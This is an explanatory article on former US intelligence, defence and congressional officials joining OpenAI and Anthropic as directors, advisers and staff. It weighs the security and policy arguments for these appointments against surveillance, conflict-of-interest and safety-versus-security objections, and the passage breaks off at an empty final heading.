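# Former intelligence officials at AI companies: the national-security case and the concerns about oversight

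## Who has moved from the security services to AI companies, and into what roles

Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, ran the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command from 2018 to February 2024. On 13 June 2024 he joined the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. He is the best known of the former US intelligence, security and defence officials who have become directors, advisers or employees of AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

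The labs present these people as protection against foreign spies and as guides to government work. Critics think their appointments could give the state a hold over a technology that much of the public now uses. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, denounced Nakasone's appointment almost immediately. The appointees have less in common than either side tends to assume. Some ran spy agencies, while others managed budgets or served in the Senate, and only a couple have a vote that affects how an AI lab is run.

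### The agencies and their secrets

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. The same officer has usually led both the NSA and Cyber Command, the part of the military that fights in computer networks. The CIA gathers intelligence abroad, largely through human sources, analyses it for the president and carries out covert operations. The FBI works mostly inside the United States, where it enforces federal law and leads counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. The NSA, CIA and FBI all belong to the intelligence community, a group of agencies that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates.

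Officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret when they judge that its release would damage national security. To read it, a person needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and must need that particular material for their work. Former officials who move to a private company normally lose this access unless an agency or a cleared contractor sponsors them again, but they must always keep the secrets they learned in government. Nakasone's former posts therefore do not indicate what classified information he may read today.

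AI labs have to keep their model weights secret. These are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, outside the company's rules and without repeating the expensive training. When OpenAI (2024) announced Nakasone's appointment, it listed model weights, training supercomputers and customer data among the things it had to secure.

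### The appointments since 2024

OpenAI was rebuilding its board when Nakasone joined, after the previous directors briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Current and former employees were also accusing the company of putting profit before safety, the Sun Journal reported in June 2024. Nakasone was a career Army officer who had served with cyber units in South Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan. He had helped to create Cyber Command and led it for longer than anyone else.

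The largest group joined on 27 August 2025, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, named eleven people to a new National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council (Anthropic, 2025). Three had held senior posts in the intelligence agencies. David Cohen had been deputy director of the CIA. Dave Luber, a civil servant for 38 years, had directed cybersecurity at the NSA and had earlier been executive director of Cyber Command. Christopher Fonzone had been general counsel of ODNI, the office that coordinates the agencies. The other eight came from Congress, the Pentagon, the nuclear weapons programme and a think tank.

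Several council members held other positions when they joined. Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defense, sat on the board of Leidos, a large government contractor, and former senator Roy Blunt sat on the board of Nightwing, a cyber company. Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, both former national security advisers to congressional leaders, were serving on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission reports to Congress, so "former official" doesn't quite describe either of them.

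Vinh Nguyen, another NSA veteran, works with Anthropic outside the council. He was the agency's first chief responsible AI officer and its chief data scientist for operations, and he also served as the intelligence community's most senior cyber analyst. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Vinh Nguyen* profile lists him as a senior fellow there and a "senior technical advisor" to Anthropic, but gives no start date for the Anthropic role. He also runs his own advisory firm and advises a health company, so his work for Anthropic looks like one of several engagements.

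Staff hires have drawn less notice. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had also hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching the company's own staff. The summary gives no names or numbers for either group.

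Two further recruits came from defence. James Baker (not the former secretary of state) led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-run trends in technology and war but does not collect intelligence, from 2015 to 2025. On 1 May 2026 Anthropic announced him as its "strategist-in-residence", to lead analysis of how AI affects US institutions and competition with China, according to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026). Dan Driscoll was secretary of the Army, the civilian who runs that service, until September 2026, when he left after months of tension with the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. On 2 November OpenAI appointed him to a new post, senior counselor for national security modernization, to advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, particularly among US allies. He will also explain to OpenAI's teams what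 national security institutions need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*, adds that he had been acting director of the ATF, the federal agency for firearms and explosives offences, which is a law enforcement role rather than an intelligence one.

| Date | Person | Main former post | Background | New role | Type of role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
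| 13 June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | Director, NSA; commander, US Cyber Command | Intelligence | OpenAI board; Safety and Security Committee | Director, committee member |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | National Security Council and State Department staff; Defense Policy Board | Foreign policy | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust; advisory council from August 2025 | Trustee, adviser |
| August 2025 | Aristedes Mahairas | FBI, nearly 24 years | Intelligence and policing | OpenAI global head of corporate security | Employee |
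| 27 August 2025 | David Cohen | Deputy director, CIA | Intelligence | Anthropic advisory council | Adviser |
| 27 August 2025 | Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity, NSA | Intelligence | Anthropic advisory council | Adviser |
| 27 August 2025 | Christopher Fonzone | General counsel, ODNI | Intelligence (law) | Anthropic advisory council | Adviser |
| 27 August 2025 | Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense | Defence | Anthropic advisory council | Adviser |
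| 27 August 2025 | Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Nuclear weapons | Anthropic advisory council | Adviser |
| 27 August 2025 | Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Nuclear weapons | Anthropic advisory council | Adviser |
| 27 August 2025 | Roy Blunt | US senator; member of the intelligence committee | Congress | Anthropic advisory council | Adviser |
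| 27 August 2025 | Jon Tester | US senator; chairman of the defence appropriations subcommittee | Congress | Anthropic advisory council | Adviser |
| 27 August 2025 | Josh Hodges | National security adviser to the House speaker | Congress (staff) | Anthropic advisory council | Adviser |
| 27 August 2025 | Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to the Senate majority leader | Congress (staff) | Anthropic advisory council | Adviser |
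| 1 May 2026 | James Baker | Director, Office of Net Assessment | Defence | Anthropic strategist-in-residence | Staff, advisory duties |
| 2 November 2026 | Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | Defence | OpenAI senior counselor | Staff, advisory duties |
| No date given | Vinh Nguyen | Chief responsible AI officer, NSA | Intelligence | Anthropic senior technical advisor | Adviser |

Of these sixteen people, six come from the intelligence agencies, if the FBI counts as one. Three come from the Pentagon, two from the nuclear weapons programme, four from Congress or its staff, and one, Fontaine, from foreign policy. Press accounts often merge these groups. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) places Driscoll in an "expanding roster of former military officials" and gives Nakasone as the earlier case. Both men fit that description,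 since Driscoll had served as an Army officer, but people have different concerns about each. Nakasone ran an agency that intercepts communications, so his critics worry about users' messages. Driscoll ran an organisation of nearly a million soldiers that buys enormous quantities of equipment and software, so the concern about him is contracts. Tester oversaw $800 billion in defence and intelligence spending but never ran a spy agency. Blunt is harder to classify, because he sat on the Senate intelligence committee, which supervises the agencies and whose members learn a good deal of what they do.

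Other companies have made comparable appointments, though the clearest examples are not intelligence veterans. The Sun Journal noted in 2024 that retired generals sat on the board of Google Public Sector, which sells cloud services to governments. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, joined Meta's board in April 2025 and became the company's president in January 2026. The former British prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. These appointments are not enough to rank the companies, because Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI or a Chinese or European lab could employ many former intelligence officers in its security department without announcing any of them.

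### What each role allows

A director has the widest formal rights. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, entitles each director to inspect the company's books and records for any purpose related to the role. The board votes on hiring and dismissing the chief executive and on the largest decisions, so one director among eight or ten can decide very little alone. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and stockholders can sue over a breach. Delaware lets a company waive damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A director who secretly served a former agency's interests would therefore risk having to pay damages, while one who asked too few questions probably would not. Directors of a listed company, which Anthropic became in November 2026, can also be liable to investors for false statements in the share prospectus.

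OpenAI's board has given its Safety and Security Committee much more power since Nakasone joined. In June 2024 the committee, which included Altman, could only make recommendations to the full board on what OpenAI called "critical safety and security decisions". That September OpenAI made it an independent oversight body led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman left the committee, and Nakasone remained as one of its four members.

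The committee has held its present position since October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit foundation controls the corporation, and the two have separate boards with nearly the same members. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have contested the reorganisation, obtained commitments about the committee before letting it go ahead. The committee belongs to the foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release. As a member, Nakasone shares in this veto, a power that almost nobody else in the table can match. The committee has a say over OpenAI's government contracts only where they raise a safety or security question.

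Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company indirectly, through its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect and remove directors. In the original design, set out in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority.

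Trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders, and they choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, as the company explained when it announced another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. They do not run the company or approve its models. They have no financial stake in it, which is meant to free them to favour the public over the stockholders. They have a legal duty to serve the trust's purpose, which matches the company's public mission. Under the 2023 design, the company and large, long-standing stockholders could enforce that duty. The arrangement has few precedents, so it is uncertain how a court would judge a trustee who chose directors badly.

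The trustee with a security background is Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anthropic cited his time at the National Security Council, the State Department, in Congress and, for four years, on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. He has never led an intelligence agency. As a trustee he helps choose the company's directors, and as a member of the advisory council he advises the company on its government work. Trustees can also become employees. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Cuéllar would become its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of relations with governments.

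The council has no vote. Anthropic says its remit is to "identify and develop high-impact applications" for the United States and close allies, deepen partnerships with the public sector and support industry standards. Advisers see what the company chooses to show them, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and the company may ignore their recommendations. Giving advice does not in itself give them the legal duties of a director. An adviser who leaked company secrets would face a claim for breach of contract, and any former official, whether an adviser or in another of these roles, could go to prison for disclosing classified information. Advisers can still have influence through conversations with former colleagues or the chief executive, but no minutes are kept of these.

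Unlike directors, employees answer to a manager who can overrule or dismiss them, and they have no say in who runs the company, but their daily access can far exceed a director's. A head of corporate security decides who may enter which rooms and opens investigations into leaks. People in "internal risk" roles may look at what colleagues download or whom they meet. Senior officers of a Delaware company owe it duties much like a director's, while ordinary staff are bound by their contracts and a general duty of loyalty. Baker and Driscoll don't fit neatly into this group because they have staff titles but their announced duties are analysis and advice.

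Only two of the sixteen have a formal vote over how a lab is governed. Nakasone is a director, and Fontaine has a vote in choosing directors. The council members are well known but have no authority. The former FBI and CIA officers in the security departments are the most likely to handle sensitive company information every day, but Mahairas is the only one whose identity is public.

### How far the list shows a trend

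Older technology companies recruited former security officials before AI labs did. Amazon put Keith Alexander on its board in September 2020, more than six years after he retired as head of the NSA and Cyber Command, the posts Nakasone later held. Amazon was already a large supplier of cloud computing to the government. OpenAI was then a small research company, and its rules prohibited the use of its products for "military and warfare" until January 2024, according to the Sun Journal. Some of the change since 2024 may be AI labs adopting the practices of older and larger technology companies. The gap between leaving office and joining a company looks shorter now (about four months for Nakasone and two for Driscoll, against more than six years for Alexander), though three people are a poor sample, and the legal limits on jobs after office are a separate matter.

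No systematic count of former officials at AI companies exists. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports the nearest substitute, hiring figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce-tracking firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI labs use, hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

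At both labs, the yearly number had more than doubled with several weeks of 2026 left. But the figures count people by the job they were hired for, so they would include a counterintelligence analyst who came from a bank and omit a former CIA officer hired to sell to the government. Both labs have also grown very fast, so every department was likely to grow, and the figures do not show whether security staff became a larger share of all staff.

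The other evidence is the judgement of journalists and academics. Intelligence Online, a trade publication that covers the spy services, reported in *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (18 November 2026) that the poaching of former agency chiefs was accelerating. Gwanhoo Lee of American University, whom Rogelberg interviewed, called Driscoll's hiring "a continuation of their trend" at OpenAI. Both may well be right, but announced appointments are a poor measure of the rate of hiring. Companies publicise a general who joins the board but not an investigator who joins the security office. Reporters also look harder after a scandal, and two spy stories broke in the autumn of 2026, one about a listening device in an OpenAI conference room and the other about Nvidia's chief executive. The increase in counterintelligence hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI is reasonably well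 established, but nobody has measured whether former agency heads are joining AI companies faster than they joined Amazon, Google and the defence contractors in earlier years.

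## The case for the appointments

Supporters of the appointments argue that labs need protection from hostile states, that democratic governments need help in using AI, and that labs and governments must be able to warn each other of danger. They can also argue that decisions affecting war and surveillance should involve someone who has been accountable for such decisions before, though OpenAI did not put it this way when it appointed Nakasone. These reasons justify different jobs, so a good argument for hiring a counterintelligence investigator may be a weak one for choosing a director.

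### Defence against hostile states

OpenAI presented Nakasone mainly as a security appointment, saying he would help protect the company from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors" (Fortune, 2024).

The argument starts with the need to protect a model's weights from theft. A company cannot take back a stolen copy, so it has to stop nearly every attempt. Criminals tend to move on when a target becomes too much trouble, but a foreign intelligence service can keep trying for years, and can recruit an employee if it fails to get through the network. On this view, the people with the most practice against such opponents are current and former employees of the NSA, the CIA and the FBI.

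In February 2025 Nakasone told a security conference that the United States was falling "increasingly behind" its adversaries in cyberspace, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA, Cyber Command chief Paul Nakasone says U.S. falling behind*. He pointed to Chinese government-backed breaches of American telecommunications companies, and asked how soon an AI agent would be able to move through a network, adapt to its layout and evade its defences.

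By October 2026, Nakasone was citing figures from the security firm CrowdStrike on how quickly intruders spread from the first machine they break into to others. This took hours when he took command in 2018 and an average of 29 minutes in 2025, he said in a talk covered by Otto (2026) in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*. Defenders used to allow themselves one minute to notice an intrusion, ten to decide what to do and sixty to do it, which is now too slow for the average attack. He argues for constant work on defences instead of occasional reactions, and said in remarks quoted in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* that organisations should improve their code and protective measures "not once, but all the time".

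Nakasone also thinks there is a deadline. In the October talk he described a "defender's window", a period in which adversaries have not yet made full use of AI against critical infrastructure. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had used almost the same words in an open letter that August (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). Google had argued even earlier that defenders were ahead "for now" and that industry and government had to work together to keep it that way. Nakasone's warning may be right, but it is also the position of OpenAI, on whose board he sits, so it shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

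The weakest premise is that few people outside the agencies have faced such opponents. CrowdStrike, the source of the 29-minute figure, is a private company. *Why Empowering Private Companies to Fight Cybercrime Had to Happen* (2026), an essay from CNAS, the think tank Fontaine heads, argues that individuals and companies have been on the front lines in cyberspace for decades while the government struggled to keep up. If so, many private defenders have fought state hackers. The agencies' advantage is probably larger against human spies, because few private employers have had to investigate whether a trusted colleague is working for a foreign service.

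All this supports hiring people like Mahairas and the "internal risk" staff, who do the daily security work. It doesn't by itself require a board seat, since directors don't do that work. The case for Nakasone's appointment also depends on the claim that boards tend to neglect security unless a member can judge whether the security chief's reports are credible and push for more security funding. That is plausible, but a former security chief from a large bank or cloud company could also fill that role.

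OpenAI (2024) also said Nakasone would help it learn how AI can detect and respond to cyberattacks on others, and named hospitals, schools and financial institutions as frequent targets. This reason for the appointment has little to do with protecting OpenAI's own secrets, and an adviser or a product team could do the work without a vote on the board.

### Knowing what governments need

Anthropic said its advisory council was meant to help the United States and "closely allied democracies" keep "enduring technological advantages" over their rivals. Altman made a similar case in an interview reported in Vanderbilt University's *Sam Altman on future AI* (2025). He said he wants the United States and other democracies to be the ones that build AI, and to build it "aligned with our values".

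Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave the fullest version of the argument on a panel in July 2025. He previously coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. In the transcript, *Cracking the Code* (Aspen Security Forum, 2025), he divides competition with China into three races: building the most advanced models, getting other countries to use them, and putting them to work in one's own government. He says the United States could win the first two and still face a "strategic surprise" if its agencies adopted AI too slowly.

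The White House has since accepted much of this. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 commits the government to using the most capable AI, according to *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026). It also directs agencies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the technology (quoted by the cybersecurity site Threatbeat).

AI companies hire former officials because engineers rarely know how an intelligence analyst or an army logistics office works. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's government business and spoke on the same panel as Chhabra, said that when she arrived about eighteen months earlier she was, with perhaps one exception, the first person there with any national security background. Driscoll's job is meant to fill that gap. Constantin reported that Driscoll said on joining that national security needs were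 changing faster than at any time in fifty years. He expects AI to cut through paperwork, make sense of more information and get answers to the right person sooner. Rogelberg noted that, as Army secretary, Driscoll had pushed for commercial software in place of custom military programs. He therefore knows the buying process from the inside.

Mulligan's own remarks complicate the argument. The Pentagon normally works out its requirements in private and then asks industry to meet them. With AI, she said, "the government doesn't know what it needs", and the labs have a better idea than it does. She also expected military personnel and serving intelligence officers to come up with the best uses once they had the tools. If she is right, a former official cannot simply give engineers a list of the government's needs, because no such list exists. Former officials can still make a more modest but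 useful contribution by explaining how the work is done, which data an agency holds and who could approve a trial.

If requirements are changing as fast as Driscoll claims, an official's knowledge must go out of date quickly, and the most valuable recruits will be those who left office most recently. Their moves also raise the most questions about conflicts of interest.

The argument fits Driscoll's and Nguyen's advisory posts and the seats on Anthropic's council, none of which needs a vote. A sales team needs the same knowledge, and Gwanhoo Lee, the academic whom Rogelberg interviewed, reads Driscoll's hiring as a way to build up the company's government business.

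### Warnings between labs and agencies

Private companies are developing AI without the "seat at the table" that Mulligan said the government had for nuclear science, GPS and the internet. She wanted officials to see "under the hood" of the most advanced models before release. She said this happened only occasionally in 2025, and that it happened because people like her and Chhabra told their companies they had to talk to the national security community.

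AI labs and the government can give each other useful information. Chhabra pointed out that labs employ teams to watch how adversaries try to misuse their models, and that the government needs to know what these teams find. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign services and weapons that a lab cannot learn on its own. Anthropic had nuclear experts from the Department of Energy assess whether its models might reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. An engineer without a clearance would have trouble judging a model's answers about these weapons, because the correct information is secret.

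Personal trust is supposed to make these exchanges faster. Officials will probably take a call from a former deputy director of the CIA sooner than one from a stranger at a technology company. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) reports that Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Nakasone a "huge get" for OpenAI and said nobody in the security community was more respected. Such contacts are more valuable when elections bring in new officials. Mulligan recalled that labs had spent a long time explaining the technology to senior officials who were then replaced after the 2024 election, which set the labs back six months or more. Anthropic's council looks well designed for this problem, since it includes people who served under both Trump and Biden and former aides to congressional leaders of both parties.

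The government officials AI labs deal with increasingly work in intelligence. The NSA has a leading role in a voluntary programme for testing models, and its deputy director has said the agency wants access to all of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took charge of AI policy at the White House, including its domestic and economic aspects (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Staff who know how these offices work are therefore more useful to a lab than they were in 2024.

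But a formal programme also weakens the case for personal channels. Mulligan was describing a time when contact was improvised. If the NSA routinely tests models, former officials matter mainly for what the tests miss, such as a sudden discovery between releases. Closer contact also need not lead to stricter rules, since a government could understand the models very well and still choose to do little about them. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asked for deeper collaboration with industry while warning against overregulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

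Hiring by AI companies can also deprive the government of technical talent, a problem Nakasone has described himself. He said in October that agencies were competing with companies for such talent, that the average age in the government's national security workforce was 47, and that 13.5% of the workforce could retire immediately. Appointing a retired general to a board doesn't add to the agencies' losses, but hiring a mid-career specialist does, and it leaves the government less able to understand the models that the specialist has gone to work on.

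This argument favours staff jobs like Mulligan's and Chhabra's, with council members as a useful addition. A director could make the same phone calls, but having a board vote wouldn't help with them. Public appearances by directors can also blur roles. In 2025, Nakasone interviewed Altman at a summit held by Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security. The university's account of the event described Nakasone as the institute's founding director but left out that he sat on the board of Altman's company.

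### Decisions about war and surveillance

Only the argument that former officials have experience with decisions about war and surveillance is a direct reason to give them board seats. It is also the argument that the companies' own statements support least. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, praised Nakasone's experience "in areas like cybersecurity", and Nakasone said the company's mission matched his values and his experience of public service, but neither mentioned war or surveillance.

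A supporter can point to what has happened since the appointments. In July 2025 Mulligan said that OpenAI was not in the business of enabling mass surveillance or removing humans from critical decisions, and that it would have to "stress test" its policies as models improved. Chhabra thought that nobody had properly worked out how to use AI agents in combat. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network. A company in that position has to decide which military and intelligence uses to allow, and most technology executives have never had to defend such a decision to anyone but customers and investors.

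As head of the NSA, Nakasone answered to the president and to the intelligence committees of Congress, and a special court supervised part of the agency's surveillance. At Cyber Command, he ran operations to disrupt Iranian and Russian hackers. Someone with that record should know which questions to ask when an agency describes a planned use of AI as lawful and limited, and should be less easily swayed by military rank or a classified briefing.

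Former officials bring their opinions as well as their experience, though. Nakasone told reporters in 2025 that he agreed with calls for more offensive cyber operations, and he thought there was room to be "more forthcoming" about what Cyber Command had done. A board that wants his judgement also gets these views, so the argument for appointing former officials is stronger for one such director among several than for a board full of them. The argument also applies to people who haven't run agencies. Blunt and Tester had experience holding agency heads to account from the Senate, yet Anthropic made both men advisers without a vote.

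### Selection, pay and the facts in doubt

When OpenAI announced Nakasone's appointment, it did not explain how it had found him, whether it had considered anyone else or what it would pay him. Anthropic likewise did not say how it chose the members of its council, what it would pay them or how long they would serve. Some of the pay may become public. American nonprofits must list their directors' pay in a public tax return, which should cover Nakasone's role at the OpenAI foundation, and listed companies must publish what they pay directors and top executives. Neither rule covers an ordinary outside adviser. Because OpenAI did not describe its selection process, outsiders cannot tell whether it set out to find a security expert or specifically a former NSA director.

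The arguments also rest on assumptions that the companies' statements take for granted. The security argument holds only if former agency staff stop thefts that equally well-paid specialists from private industry would miss. The case for hiring former officials to advise on government needs holds only if their knowledge stays current after they leave and engineers build something different because of it. Personal contacts help with warnings only if agencies respond to them sooner than to the formal tests, and if former officials pass on bad news about their own company's models as readily as news about foreign hackers. The case for Nakasone's board seat depends on whether Congress and the courts actually held him to account at the NSA, and whether OpenAI brings its difficult military and surveillance decisions to the directors before it signs the contracts.

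## The case against, and the view that the appointments matter little

The morning after OpenAI announced Nakasone's appointment, Edward Snowden wrote on X that there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board, and called the decision a "willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". Roytburg (2024), in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*, recalls that Snowden had already attacked the company in 2023 for keeping its training data secret. Other people soon raised different objections, including military contracts, rivalry with China and the board's limited technical knowledge.

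### Surveillance

Snowden didn't say what the one reason was, but he came closer to an argument in a second post, quoted in The Decoder's *Edward Snowden warns against ChatGPT and OpenAI*. He wrote that combining AI with two decades of mass surveillance data would "put truly terrible powers in the hands of an unaccountable few". Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read, and AI could read the rest. TweakTown's *Edward Snowden warns public about OpenAI after it appointed an NSA director* quotes Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, who expected mass surveillance to become the biggest use of AI and so thought hiring the former head of the NSA had "some solid logic behind it". Rather and Toomey, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), note that the NSA describes itself as the leader among US intelligence agencies in developing and deploying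 AI.

OpenAI could help with surveillance by handing over its users' conversations or by supplying software that searches data the government already holds. Snowden's second post, Green's remark and civil-liberties organisations' objections to OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon are all about the software. Handing over conversations is the more alarming prospect, though, because people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses and marriages.

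The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed out that the contract language OpenAI had released ruled out only "intentional" surveillance of Americans. The government has long described its collection of Americans' messages to people abroad as incidental, so the ban might not cover it. EFF concluded that the public should not have to rely on "a small group of people", whether chief executives or Pentagon officials, to protect its liberties. That objection applies even if a former general on the board means well, because his good judgement protects users only while he stays on the board and wins the vote.

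Defenders can answer that the NSA doesn't need an ally on the board. It has legal powers over any American company, and a director who secretly arranged access for it would break his duty of loyalty. OpenAI has also worked less closely with the NSA than Snowden's theory predicts. In March 2026 Altman said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a change to the contract.

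The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) stressed that OpenAI had not published that contract. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told the outlet he did not believe the contract contained the provision. Carson co-founded a political committee that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept has sued OpenAI over copyright, so neither is disinterested. OpenAI could settle the matter by releasing the clause.

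### Favours and access

Government-ethics critics worry more about favours than about spying. An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it gently while still in office, and the company may later use that person's contacts to reach decision-makers whom its rivals can't. Neither requires a bribe or even a conversation. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), from the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, describes such hiring as a way for the industry to get what it wants, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts".

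By August 2026 the group had found 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. They include Mulligan, Chhabra and Sasha Baker, who served at the Pentagon and the National Security Council and now works on national security policy at OpenAI. Others came from the Commerce, Justice and Treasury departments. The count covers one administration and relies on targeted searches, so it probably misses people. Still, it suggests that the famous spy chiefs have drawn attention away from a larger group of policy staff, who know the people writing rules and awarding contracts.

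Driscoll's case shows how hard it is to detect favouritism. As Army secretary he pushed for commercial software, and then he joined OpenAI, which sells it. A secretary with no thought of working there could have made the same decision for good reasons, so no one can infer his motive from the policy. Gwanhoo Lee still thought the move could raise concerns about conflicts of interest, Rogelberg reported.

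Supporters reply that people who know the rules help a company obey them. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) describes this argument and the claim that moves from government to industry encourage regulators to enforce the law aggressively, presumably because a tough record shows employers an official's skill. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) concedes that cuts to the civil service may have pushed out people who had meant to stay, but adds that they could have found work outside AI.

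The conflict is plainer when someone works for the government and a company at the same time than when a former official leaves the government before joining a company. In July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate four technology executives whom the Army had recruited, including OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil. The committee complained that they had kept their industry jobs, according to MeriTalk. A year later Senator Warren's office (2026) published her objections to a Pentagon plan to bring finance, technology and defence insiders into a new contracting office, on salaries of up to $438,000.

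### Security in place of safety

Nakasone's committee has both "safety" and "security" in its name, but critics concerned with AI safety fear that OpenAI will neglect safety. Security means protecting a model from theft and sabotage. A lab could guard its weights perfectly and still release a model that is dangerous to people, which is the risk that safety work addresses.

In 2024, several safety researchers had recently left OpenAI. Axios reported that Jan Leike, who had helped lead its long-term safety work, was among the former employees who accused the company of putting speed first. The Decoder observed that the departing researchers feared losing control of a future superhuman AI, which has little to do with everyday cybersecurity. On this view, OpenAI responded to its critics by appointing a cybersecurity expert, which did not address their concern.

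On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI-safety researchers, one reader of OpenAI's announcement welcomed the attention to security but noted that the company kept adding eminent people with no technical knowledge of AI. If engineers told such a board that a system was unsafe, the reader argued, the directors could not weigh the evidence and would have to decide whom to believe. Someone suggested that the directors could fix this within a year by studying fifteen hours a week. The reply was that OpenAI's tax return for 2022 listed some outside directors as working three hours a week.

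Critics also expect people from the security world to see any delay as helping China. Nakasone told the Washington Post that he wanted American companies to "have the lead" in AI, and Kate Krauss called this his "hobby horse" on Liberationtech, a mailing list about technology and civil society. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules to stay ahead is self-defeating. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its rules to stay ahead may soon lose its lead as well.

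In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) compare AI with nuclear power. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit on the risk from nuclear plants, about 100 deaths a year for every million people. Elected representatives and regulators helped decide how much danger the public should accept. AI has no agreed limits of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the labs of using talk of an arms race to set the limits themselves, and also blame some AI-safety organisations.

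The best reply is that whoever steals a model's weights can remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so safety depends partly on security. Nakasone's wish for an American lead is also compatible with strict testing.

OpenAI has since added more technical expertise to its board. Paul Christiano, who led its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021, joined the board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He had advised the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation but did not come from the security services. The appointment addresses the complaint about expertise, but it came more than two years after Nakasone's.

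### Users outside the United States

OpenAI's assurances offer little to people abroad, because the contract passages that EFF quotes forbid domestic surveillance only of "U.S. persons and nationals". A company in Germany or Brazil may reasonably ask why it should send its documents to a firm with a former NSA director on the board. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Paul Nakasone Joins OpenAI's Board of Directors* (2024) could not see how the appointment would increase international clients' trust. *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026), from the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, quotes Wolfie Christl's warning about feeding bulk personal data into "opaque and often dysfunctional AI systems", where errors and bias can do more harm.

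A defender would say that foreign clients must deal with American law whichever American supplier they choose, and that they benefit if Nakasone helps keep Russian or Chinese hackers out of their files. Both points are fair, but anyone who makes the first accepts that the risk is real. OpenAI is open about its allegiance. Altman said after Driscoll's hiring that the United States could work with other countries to "spread the adoption of democratic AI". That will reassure an allied defence ministry more than a user in a country that Washington distrusts.

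### Why the appointments may matter little

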